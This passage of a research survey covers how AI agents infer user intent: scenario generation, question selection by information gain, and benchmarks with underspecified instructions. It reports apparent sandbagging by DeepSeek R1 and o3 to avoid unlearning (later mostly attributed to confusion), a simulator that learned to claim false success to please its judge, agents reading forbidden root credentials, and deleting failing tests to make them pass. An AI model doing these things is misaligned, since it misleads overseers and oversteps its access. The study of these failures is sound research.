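Neither system looks for scenarios in which possible intents lead to different actions. The Qwen team varied the starting conditions, reworded tasks, adjusted their difficulty and introduced errors that exposed weaknesses in the agents. Dong and colleagues selected for variety, difficulty and answers that a computer can check. Their formal model gives the user a hidden intent, but each finished task has one request and one stored answer.

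For tasks with a checking script, Dong and colleagues ran an agent five times and kept the task if at least two runs succeeded. Suppose an instruction has two reasonable readings, the stored answer follows one of them, and the agent picks each reading half the time. If the agent always succeeds when it picks the stored reading, there is an 81% chance that at least two of the five runs will succeed. The ambiguous task would usually stay in the dataset, where it would look difficult because runs that followed the other reading would count as failures.

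A designer could adapt the method by writing two scripts for each task, one for each hypothesis. In the calendar example, the first would run the existing tests, and the second would compare the function with a trusted calendar. The scenario is promising if some runs pass the first script and others pass the second, but none passes both. If the agent could edit the incorrect test, some runs would pass both scripts, revealing the flaw in the scenario. This works well for code, but not for tasks whose results a script cannot check.

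### Scenarios built around conflicting values

Work on conflicting values comes closer because it selects for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, which are developers' documents on how their models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favours one value. After removing refusals and incomplete drafts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

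Twelve models from four companies responded to each request. Another model rated every response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. If $r_i^v$ is the rating of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement in scenario $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D(x) = \max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v,\ldots,r_{12}^v\big)$$

A score of at least 1.5 means that at least two models differ by 3 points or more, as when one strongly favours a value and another is neutral. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models. Removing near-duplicates, while favouring scenarios with high disagreement, left 43,960 scenarios.

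Disagreement between models helped find faults in the specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used language models as judges to check the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges found a problem with all five responses in 1.1% of random scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. But the judges agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they read the specification differently.

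However, models can disagree about how to respond even when the user's intent is clear. One user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. The models may disagree about whether to comply, but their responses provide no information about what she wants. The filter can also discard useful scenarios. If all twelve models report the wrong leap-year test, it would remove that scenario even though the scenario separates two hypotheses about what the programmer wants.

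The paper compares its filter to "query by committee", an older method that asks about cases on which several candidate models disagree. The committee members in that method represent answers that still fit the evidence, whereas the filter's twelve commercial models do not represent twelve hypotheses about one user. An easy fix would be to run a single model with a different hypothesis in each prompt, then calculate the same score.

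Other studies choose conflicts more systematically. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 pairs of values, such as power and universalism, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges values in a circle with opposed motives on opposite sides. These pairs cover the main conflicts in the theory with far fewer combinations than random sampling. However, a list of basic values would not include task-specific goals, such as making the tests report success or making the code correct.

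*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses several language models to check that each draft scenario has a genuine conflict, two comparably defensible sides and balanced wording. Requiring a genuine conflict and balanced wording would also suit reward identification, but requiring comparably defensible sides could do harm, because it removes scenarios in which one reading is much worse than the other. A learner needs some of these scenarios to avoid serious misunderstandings.

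### How a scenario goes wrong

Scenarios in which plausible intents lead to different actions are usually rare in ordinary use. If two hypotheses about a person's intent often predicted different actions, the person's everyday behaviour would already have shown which one fits better. A simulator trained on ordinary interactions therefore has little data on these scenarios. Filtering for scenarios where the hypotheses disagree makes this problem worse, because it selects for the simulator's mistakes.

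Suppose one draft in 1,000 really separates two hypotheses, while simulator errors create a false disagreement in one draft in 100. The filter would keep about ten false scenarios for every real one. Even with a simulator that is 99% accurate, about 91% of the scenarios kept would be false.

The Qwen simulator has at least one gap of this kind. For phones, browsers and desktops, the team left out recorded runs disrupted by environment failures, such as web errors and missing files. That is sensible for teaching a model how actions normally change a screen. But suppose a user asks an agent to buy a gift from a particular shop and the website fails. Whether the agent should wait or buy it elsewhere depends on what the user cares about, and the simulator was trained on few such failures in these environments.

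Training a simulator can also add errors. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model started adding claims that an operation had succeeded to its predictions, because they raised the judge's score. The team reduced this with stricter scoring and scripts that check some answers. A false report of success would be especially harmful in the programmer's scenario, where the question is whether she cares about the report or the code.

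For code, a designer can avoid these errors by running the final scenario in a real environment. A simulated conversation with a colleague can't be checked this way, so someone has to judge whether the replies are plausible. The Qwen team found this kind of judgement unreliable as a training signal. When it rewarded the simulator for responses that a judge thought could be real, training barely progressed, partly because the judge rejected responses that were almost identical to real ones. Judges ranked simulators consistently when they could compare each prediction with the real response, which doesn't exist for an invented scenario.

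Even an accurate simulator can produce a scenario that tests the wrong thing. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used a language model to generate value conflicts and play the user. The simulated user often referred to files that did not exist, such as a student's essay. If the agent responds by asking for the missing essay, its response gives no information about its values. The researchers repaired 952 of these scenarios and dropped the rest.

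On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Gerson and Aditya describe similar problems in more than 20 environments that they built to find out why models misbehave. They recommend studying behaviour that has several plausible causes and that the model's known habits do not already explain. They also recommend that the user's intent be clear, that nothing in the environment push the model towards the behaviour, and that the situation be realistic.

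In one of their examples, an unclear instruction greatly affected the results. The researchers told DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, that its developers wanted to determine whether it could be deployed. A document added that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would lose some of their abilities through further training. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. But in its written reasoning, R1 often treated the first statement as an instruction to qualify for deployment. When the researchers clarified the intent, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

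Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explained the behaviour. This may slightly overstate the case, because their changes also moved the consequences into notes for developers, where the models may have given them less weight. Still, the original test could not distinguish a model that wanted to be deployed from one that thought the user wanted it to score badly.

A scenario built on an ambiguous instruction should leave only the intent behind that instruction unclear. In the calendar example, the programmer should know that the test is wrong and that nobody can edit it, but the scenario should leave open what she wants from "make the tests pass". A designer can check this with two copies of the scenario. One adds that she wants correct code even if a test fails, and the other adds that she only needs a passing report for tonight's demonstration. If the agent does the same thing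 in both, something other than the intent is determining its action, and the scenario needs more work.

A nudge is easy to add by accident. If the comment above the test is "known bad, just get it passing", an agent that changes the function may simply be following that instruction. A scenario can also be unrealistic in less obvious ways. In one of Gerson and Aditya's environments, a guessing game accidentally reveals the location of the answer in its own code. Some models read the answer, perhaps because they took the clue to be part of the puzzle. A later section discusses the wider problem of agents that recognise artificial scenarios.

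Scenarios that separate hypotheses well are often less realistic. The easiest way to make two hypotheses predict different actions is to invent an extreme case, such as a programmer who will lose her job unless a false test passes within a minute. Her choice might reflect panic more than what she normally wants from her code. A better approach is to start with a real case and change as little as possible. ReQueST did this in the racing game by starting from real images. The Qwen team started from a few real assistant runs, and Dong and colleagues from real data. Someone testing a coding agent could take a working repository and change one expected value in one test. However, small changes produce only scenarios close to those already recorded.

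### What is left to search

The procedure takes two hypotheses at a time, but a learner may have twenty, which makes 190 pairs. If answers were error-free and each scenario split the remaining hypotheses in half, five scenarios would be enough. But such scenarios are harder to write because the generator has to consider all twenty hypotheses at once.

The number of drafts needed depends heavily on whether the generator is told what to separate. If one random draft in 1,000 separates two hypotheses, a designer needs about 3,000 drafts for a 95% chance of finding one that does. Testing each draft five times under each hypothesis would take 30,000 agent runs. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues told their generators which values should conflict, and about 23% of the scenarios in their varied subset produced substantial divergence. At that rate, 12 drafts and 120 runs would give the same 95% chance.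 Nobody has measured the rate for intents, and it is probably lower for two similar hypotheses than for a dozen different models.

A higher success rate would also reduce the share of false scenarios. If 23% of drafts really separated the hypotheses and errors still created a false disagreement in 1% of the rest, only about 3% of the scenarios kept would be false. So it makes sense to give the generator both hypotheses and, as in the Zendo study, use a separate calculation to select scenarios.

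Someone also has to ask the generator for varied scenarios. Otherwise it may produce hundreds of versions of the wrong test and no scenarios that involve private data, spending money or deleting files.

A search for disagreement also cannot find a hypothesis that nobody has listed. ReQueST's queries with the highest predicted reward can help because they show the user what the reward model currently rates best. In the navigation task, the first reward model wrongly predicted a high reward beyond the goal. Its queries clustered there, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. A coding agent could similarly show the programmer the easiest way to make every test report success, which may be to delete the failing ones. Her objection would show that neither original hypothesis was quite right, even though nobody had anticipated that case.

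This only works if the programmer can see what is wrong. Reddy and colleagues warn that users may not be able to evaluate behaviour in long, complex tasks, such as running a public transport system. A programmer who would notice missing tests in a small library may overlook one weakened test in a change that affects 200 files.

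## Replacing demonstrations with cheaper human answers

After a generator produces a scenario that separates two intents, a person still has to respond to it. In a maze, she walks to a goal in seconds. To give a full demonstration in the calendar library, the programmer has to read the code, run the tests, work out why one of them fails and write up what she did. That might take her an hour, and nearly all of it would look the same whether she wants correct code or a passing report. Only her choice between changing the function and reporting the incorrect test separates the two hypotheses. A learner could describe the situation and ask which she would prefer, and she could answer in under a minute.

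Replacing demonstrations with quicker human answers saves more time when tasks are longer. If an agent can do a day's work on its own, each demonstration of that work takes a skilled person a day, and someone who delegates work to save time will not give many demonstrations. The person demonstrating also has to be good at the task, and many people can recognise a good contract without being able to draft one.

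### What each kind of answer costs and reveals

| Human input | What the person has to do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Do the whole task | All her choices, including ones nobody thought to ask about |
| Correction | Check the agent's work, find a fault and fix it | Where the agent went wrong and what she would have done there |
| Comparison | Read two options and pick one | Which of the two she prefers, at most one bit |
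| Revised reward | Watch the agent fail, then rewrite the scoring rule or instruction | A rule that covers many situations |
| Answer to a question | Read the question and reply | What the question asks about, and sometimes a requirement nobody had listed |

Comparisons are quick only when there is little to read. Choosing between two one-line replies takes seconds, but choosing between two software changes that each affect 200 files could take longer than writing one of them. For long tasks, it is better to have the person compare two options at a single decision point than two finished results. Corrections also require the person to read the agent's work, and they are harder to interpret because someone who leaves a part unchanged may have approved of it or may never have looked at it.

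He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, studied revised rewards. Designers usually write a reward, discover much later that it produces bad behaviour in some unusual situation, and rewrite it. He and Dragan's method searches for such situations during development and shows them to the designer early. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. A single revision can provide a lot of information, but the designer has to work out a general rule from the failure and may get it wrong.

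Few studies measure how much effort or money these inputs require. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had 388 people spend five minutes each conveying their preferences, then rate the mental effort from 1 to 7. Participants generally found labeling examples or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a paragraph about what they wanted. At the average pay of $12 an hour, a session cost about a dollar. The study did not include demonstrations, so it does not measure how they compare with answers in effort or money.

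### Expected information gain

With cheap answers, the learner can afford many questions, but it still has to choose good ones. The usual score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question will bring. Let $\theta$ be what the person wants, $x$ the question, $y$ her answer, and $H$ the entropy in bits. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(\theta\mid y,x)]\big]$$

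Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up my inbox". She may want it to delete or archive messages, to include everything or only newsletters, and to include or leave out unread messages. These choices give eight possible intents, or 3 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Asking "Should I delete or archive?" yields 1 bit, because either answer leaves four intents. Asking "Do you want me to delete everything, even unread messages?" yields only 0.54 bits on average. A "yes" would identify her intent and yield 3 bits, but it has a one-in-eight chance, and a "no" rules out only one intent and yields 0.19 bits.

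People also make mistakes. To allow for them, it helps to write the same quantity in terms of her answers:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y\mid\theta,x)]\big]$$

The first term is how unpredictable her answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the learner knew what she wanted. If one answer in ten is wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits for both questions, so the even split gives 0.53 bits and the uneven one gives 0.25.

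This score does not account for the stakes, and neither did entropy in the mazes. A careful assistant would confirm before deleting everything, even though that question yields about half as much information. The score also leaves out the effort of answering. A question that lists twenty complete plans and asks which is right could yield 4.3 bits, but the person would have to read all twenty.

### GATE: prompting a model to ask

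The simplest method is to have the language model choose each question. Li and colleagues' version, generative active task elicitation (GATE), prompts GPT-4 for the next question using a description of the domain and the conversation so far. Any inferences GPT-4 makes about the user are implicit in how it continues the conversation. The method keeps no explicit list of hypotheses and calculates no score.

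The experiments used three kinds of question: invented examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. They covered which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After five minutes of questions, participants judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the transcript. People disagreed a good deal about these cases (0.77 bits on average, out of a possible 1), so a model that ignored the conversation could not have predicted everyone well.

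Li and colleagues scored each method by how much and how quickly it raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to the user's real judgements. GATE did better than user-written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the bread study was too small to establish a significant difference. For articles, GATE did significantly better than having people label articles from an existing collection. So prompting alone can get useful answers from real people, with about the same effort or less. The experiment did not test whether other questions would have worked better.

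### Active Task Disambiguation: splitting the candidates

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, make the hypotheses explicit. One of their examples is a request to write a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, should it return 4, 3, 5 or only 3? Their method finds such inputs as follows:

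1. The language model writes a set of candidate solutions that satisfy everything the user has specified so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions, such as "what should the function return for this list?"
3. The program works out how each candidate solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the question whose answers split the candidates most evenly, and adds the user's reply to the specification.

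The method treats all candidates as equally likely and assumes the user never answers wrongly. Under those assumptions, the evenness of the split equals the expected information gain.

For code, the third step needs no language model, because running the candidate programs shows what each one outputs. Nobody can do this calculation for an inbox. With GPT-3.5 on 48 problems from HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks, about 45% of generated programs passed hidden tests at the start. After four yes-or-no questions, the share was 71% when the model chose the questions and 86% when they were chosen by calculating information gain. With GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, the calculation raised the share by only two points on these problems (from 80% to 82%), but by twelve on the harder APPS problems (from 63% to 75%). Questions that asked for the correct output raised the APPS share further, to 87%.

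These numbers come from favourable conditions. The answers came from running a correct reference program, so they were never wrong and required no human effort. Kobalczyk and colleagues also point out that worked examples can help a model write correct code even when the request is clear, so part of the improvement may not come from resolving ambiguity.

### BED-LLM: allowing for unclear answers

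A question with evenly split answers can still reveal little if the person answering has to guess. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a questioner trying to identify a famous man. The answers to "Is he European?" and "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" are both hard to predict, with 0.97 and 0.89 bits of uncertainty in the paper's illustrative figures. But someone who knows who the man is can easily answer the first question and can only guess at the second. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains when the man's identity is known leaves 0.80 bits of information from the first question and 0.01 from the second.

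BED-LLM therefore calculates both terms of the second formula above. In each round, the language model writes a varied set of hypotheses. The program removes duplicates and any hypothesis under which an earlier answer would be too unlikely, then weights the rest equally. The model proposes questions and estimates the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

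Choudhury and colleagues tested this on Twenty Questions, with 100 hidden targets in each of three categories and a second language model answering the questions. The table shows the percentage of games in which GPT-4o had the right answer by the end, with standard errors of at most five percentage points.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a good question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
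| Prompted to reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Picked from the same candidate questions as BED-LLM | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Evenness of predicted answers only | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full information gain, hypotheses unfiltered | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The third row supports the same conclusion as Zendo. GPT-4o picked worse questions than the calculation did, even when it had good ones to choose from.

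Preferences are less clear-cut than animals, so the researchers also tested film recommendations. The questioner asked each of 200 users five multiple-choice questions about their tastes. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than a prompted model's, but selecting questions by unpredictability alone brought no improvement. However, the users were language models playing written profiles, and the same models gave the ratings. Li and colleagues had tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 personas, which behaved much like people on tasks involving articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

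Real users would also cause problems for the filter, because one mistaken answer can be enough to remove the true hypothesis, as with the hard rules in Zendo. Choudhury and colleagues chose the filter's threshold to balance strictness and tolerance, but with people it would be safer to lower a hypothesis's weight after a bad answer instead of removing it.

### Amortised selection: training the model to ask

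BED-LLM is slow because, with 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, it needs 225 answer predictions before it can ask a question. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, a workshop paper from July, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) do this computation during training instead. Their method, ASIG, trains a language model on Twenty Questions and rewards each question for its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM from the model's own filtered hypotheses. It also adds 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 for each turn without one. After training, the model writes its next question directly, 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

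They trained two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, and tested them on two new categories. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

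The smaller model improved a lot and the larger one only a little. BED-LLM did worse than the untrained model in one of the four cases, whereas Choudhury and colleagues never saw it lower the success rate. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of BED-LLM with other models, and they counted a win only if the model named the target within its 20 questions. Choudhury and colleagues counted the model's best guess at the end, even if the model had not asked about that guess. This may explain part of the difference in results.

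It's also unclear how much of ASIG's improvement comes from rewarding information gain. The smaller model learned to guess specific targets earlier, which the reward for correct guesses would encourage on its own. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. The skill barely carried over to MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. Teaching an assistant to ask good questions about intent would probably require training it on conversations about intent.

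### Are a model's beliefs good enough to choose questions?

Information gain is calculated from prior probabilities, so an assistant whose priors are wrong may fail to ask a useful question. Suppose the inbox assistant is 97% sure that the user wants read newsletters archived, when all eight intents are equally likely. It would estimate that the best yes-or-no question yields only 0.19 bits, whereas a calibrated assistant would estimate a full bit. It may therefore decide not to ask her.

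Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to start out assigning too much probability to a few hypotheses. The models also fail to keep track of the user's earlier answers, so the version without a filter found only 25% of the animals, although it used the same formula. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared weighting the candidates equally with using the probabilities that the language model assigned to them. In Twenty Questions with GPT-3.5, equal weights scored 6.2 out of 10 and the model's probabilities scored 4.1, which was lower than the 4.9 for questions the model made up directly. The better-performing method in each paper takes hypotheses from the language model but ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them.

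These tests used models from 2024 or earlier. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology. Each problem states a hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene less active in a particular line of cancer cells. The model sees results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times in four, but the squared error of their probabilities was no lower than if they had always answered 50%. Their probabilities were too low overall and moved more after each new result than the result justified. A learner that overreacts like this will overrate weak questions, because it expects every answer to be more informative than it is.

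Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give accurate probabilities, and used it to choose experiments. For each of 16 possible experiments, a second trained model generated one hypothetical result that supported the experiment's hypothesis and one that did not, and the belief model estimated how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits from the best prompted model, while a random choice yielded 0.023. When they took the hypothetical results from real experiments instead, the first experiment yielded 0.131 bits.

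The advantage is probably smaller than that ratio suggests, because the system chose experiments to score well on the same trained belief model that measured the information gained. On a more independent measure, how fast belief in the correct answer rose over successive experiments, the system did only slightly better than a prompted Opus 5. In the drug experiments, one of the three areas of biology, the best prompted models tied with the system on information gained.

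The trained model did no better than the others when prompted to pick an experiment directly, so good probabilities alone were not enough to choose good experiments. The comparison suggests that current models, like those in the Zendo study, choose tests poorly, at least in biology. It doesn't show how well the calculation would work with probabilities from Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Doing the same for human intent would require many cases in which someone knows what the person really wanted. Igoe and colleagues had 32,000 training problems with known answers in each area. When they left one area out of training, the model still gave sensibly scaled probabilities there but became much worse at telling which hypotheses were likelier. Training on biology is therefore unlikely to teach a model how people want their email handled.

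### What people cannot say in advance

One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but then accepted "user@domain.edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. Asking users about specific invented addresses was the only kind of question that helped significantly. This favours asking about concrete scenarios over asking general questions, even when the person answers in words and never performs the task.

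An example helps only if somebody thinks of it. Suppose the inbox user agrees that the assistant should archive everything older than a month, and a week later she cannot find a flight booking she made in spring. No question about dates or newsletters would have warned her, so she could revise the instruction only after it failed. A demonstration might have revealed the problem earlier, because she would have come across the booking while sorting her own mail and left it in the inbox.

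People's answers can also differ from what they do. The programmer may always answer that an agent should report a wrong test, then change the function herself on the night of a release. Her answers may describe what she wants and the change may have been a lapse under pressure, or she may care about deadlines more than she admits. Choosing between these explanations requires a judgement about which evidence to trust more, which information gain does not provide.

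A learner that collects many answers and few demonstrations will make that choice by accident. If it treats each answer as independent and right nine times in ten, five consistent answers favour "the code is correct" by 59,049 to 1. One contrary demonstration, given the same weight, only reduces the odds to 6,561 to 1. But the five answers may all come from the same idea she has of herself, which would make them little better as evidence than one. The learner would be safer using answers to narrow the hypotheses to a few, then watching what she does in a real task where those few predict different behaviour. If her behaviour contradicts her answers, the learner can show her both and ask which one the agent should follow.

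## What tests with ambiguous instructions show

In the question-asking experiments above, the learner asked a question in every round and only had to choose which one. An agent in the middle of a task also has to notice that it needs to ask. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this with underspecified instructions, which omit or leave ambiguous something the agent needs to act as the person intends. In one task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in a database, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.

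Designers usually build such a test from an existing benchmark:

1. Take a task with a complete instruction and an automatic check of the result, and confirm that agents can do it.
2. Remove or blur part of the instruction, such as the goal, the context (which file to use, for instance) or a constraint.
3. Give the agent a way to ask, usually a tool that sends its question to a simulated user who knows the missing part.
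4. Compare its success with its success on the complete version, using the same check.

### Performance lost and recovered

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated these steps for long tasks. A language model splits each instruction into segments and rates how much the task depends on each one and how easily an agent could guess it. The program deletes one or two segments, then runs agents several times on the shortened instruction. If every run fails, the missing information was critical. If the results vary, the agents are guessing. If every run reaches the same successful result, the agents didn't need the missing information. The benchmark has 285 variants of tasks from three sources: office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require many different tools.

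The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Complete instruction | Information removed | Removed, but able to ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Atlas* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
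| *Software repairs* | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept tasks that their reference models could do, and on half of the MCP-Atlas variants they chose, agents always failed without the missing information. The drop therefore does not show how often vague requests go wrong in ordinary use. How much agents recovered by asking is more informative. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 lost 53 points and got 31 of them back by asking. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 recovered completely, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, although it asked in most of its runs on MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, asking raised every model's score by only 4 to 7 points.

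Small gains in this study deserve some suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question about software repairs, but its average score for partial progress rose by 7 points when it had the tool.

### Agents ask when they are stuck

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap in the instructions for the same tasks. Each of their 48 tasks has a complete version and six variants, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task is to count the lines in a file. In one variant, the instruction is to give a suitable summary instead, and in another, it includes the file's name but not what to produce. Huang and colleagues ran each version three times with every pairing of five models and four harnesses (the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls), for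 a total of 20,160 runs.

They scored each run on whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it obeyed the intended rules, including rules that the instruction no longer mentioned. A run counts as a success only if the agent did both. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

| Gap in the instruction | Finished | Obeyed rules | Success | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
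|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The agents' questions received no reply, so the last column is an estimate. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same model and harness's average on the complete version of the task. With the goal missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the replacement raised success in those runs by about 75 points, which adds 24 points overall. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

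Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing, when they were also least able to finish. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as with the complete instruction and asked questions in only about one run in twenty. Every one of these finished runs broke a rule the instruction had left out. One agent set up a storage bucket correctly in all three of its runs, but each time it also read a file of root credentials, which it had left alone when the instruction stated the rules.

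That zero does not mean that agents break every unstated rule, because the designers had supplied tools that gave access to forbidden material, and some variants changed the descriptions of these tools as well as the request. In one task with an ambiguous constraint, the complete version identified two documents as private or secret, while the ambiguous version presented them as useful for validation, so an agent given the ambiguous version had less reason to think it shouldn't read them.

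Pu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this because their agents recovered well from missing constraints, but the two studies use "constraint" differently. On the MCP-Atlas variants with missing constraints, GPT-5.2 rose from 32.7% to 77.6% once it could ask questions. In LHAW, a constraint is often a threshold or a method, such as what makes a customer one of the "top customers", and an agent needs it to produce an answer at all. In AM-Bench, the constraints concern what the agent may access or change and what needs approval. A missing prohibition is harder for an agent to notice than a missing threshold, because the agent can finish the work without it.

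Some methods have an agent ask for clarification only when something blocks it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 conference paper, the system asks a follow-up question after a tool call fails for lack of information. Reading the root credentials would not trigger a question, because that call succeeds.

Gaps can also stay hidden until the agent has done some of the work. Each of the 300 tasks that Trinh and colleagues built has three to five gaps, many of which appear only when the agent explores the code or the database. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it had only the instruction. It solved 91% of these tasks within three attempts when it had complete information, and 39% when information was missing but it could ask for it. In software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to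 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. Part of the reason is that an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If it noticed each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it would notice all four 14% of the time.

### What they ask, and what they do with the answer

Li, Wu and Chang (2026) studied the content of agents' clarifying questions in *ClarEval*. They had GPT-4o write three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without the goal, one without technical requirements such as the sort order, and one with a vague word in place of a precise one. Three engineers checked the versions and discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. *ClarEval* instructed all eleven coding agents to clarify, so the scores measure what agents ask when told to ask.

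In a separate comparison, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems when it wrote code directly from the ambiguous versions and 89% after receiving the missing information. Problems with vague words had the lowest solve rate, at 7%. A word like "organize" looks complete, so an agent has less reason to doubt its reading of it.

GPT5-Coder was the best at recovering missing technical requirements. Over a conversation with a scripted user, it recovered 95% of them, taking an average of 1.5 turns to reach each one. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask one question at a time and identify the next gap only after the reply. The results for the user's broader intentions are harder to interpret. GPT5-Coder asked about 87% of these in a single message but only 53% over a whole conversation. If the agent started the same way in both settings, the conversation should cover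 at least as much as the single message, so the settings evidently differ in more than length.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a good question. Li, Wu and Chang credit GPT5-Coder for combining several questions in one message, because this saves the user's time. Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for faults in their agents' questions, and the most common fault was combining several questions in one. The judge found poor question quality in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points by asking, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions.

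How much an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user's availability. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different notes in its prompt. When the note described a user sitting with the agent, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive and told the agent to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. *Asking What Matters*, a 2026 study of software tasks, adds that superfluous questions can cancel out the gains from useful ones by filling the agent's context with irrelevant material.

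Using the answer seems to be the smaller problem. In runs where agents asked questions, Pu and colleagues' judge found that they failed to use the information in 7% to 15% and misinterpreted the reply in 8% to 30%. However, these are one language model's judgements, and the simulated user could draw on the original instruction. A real user may not know the answer or may have forgotten why she made the request.

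### The model and the software around it

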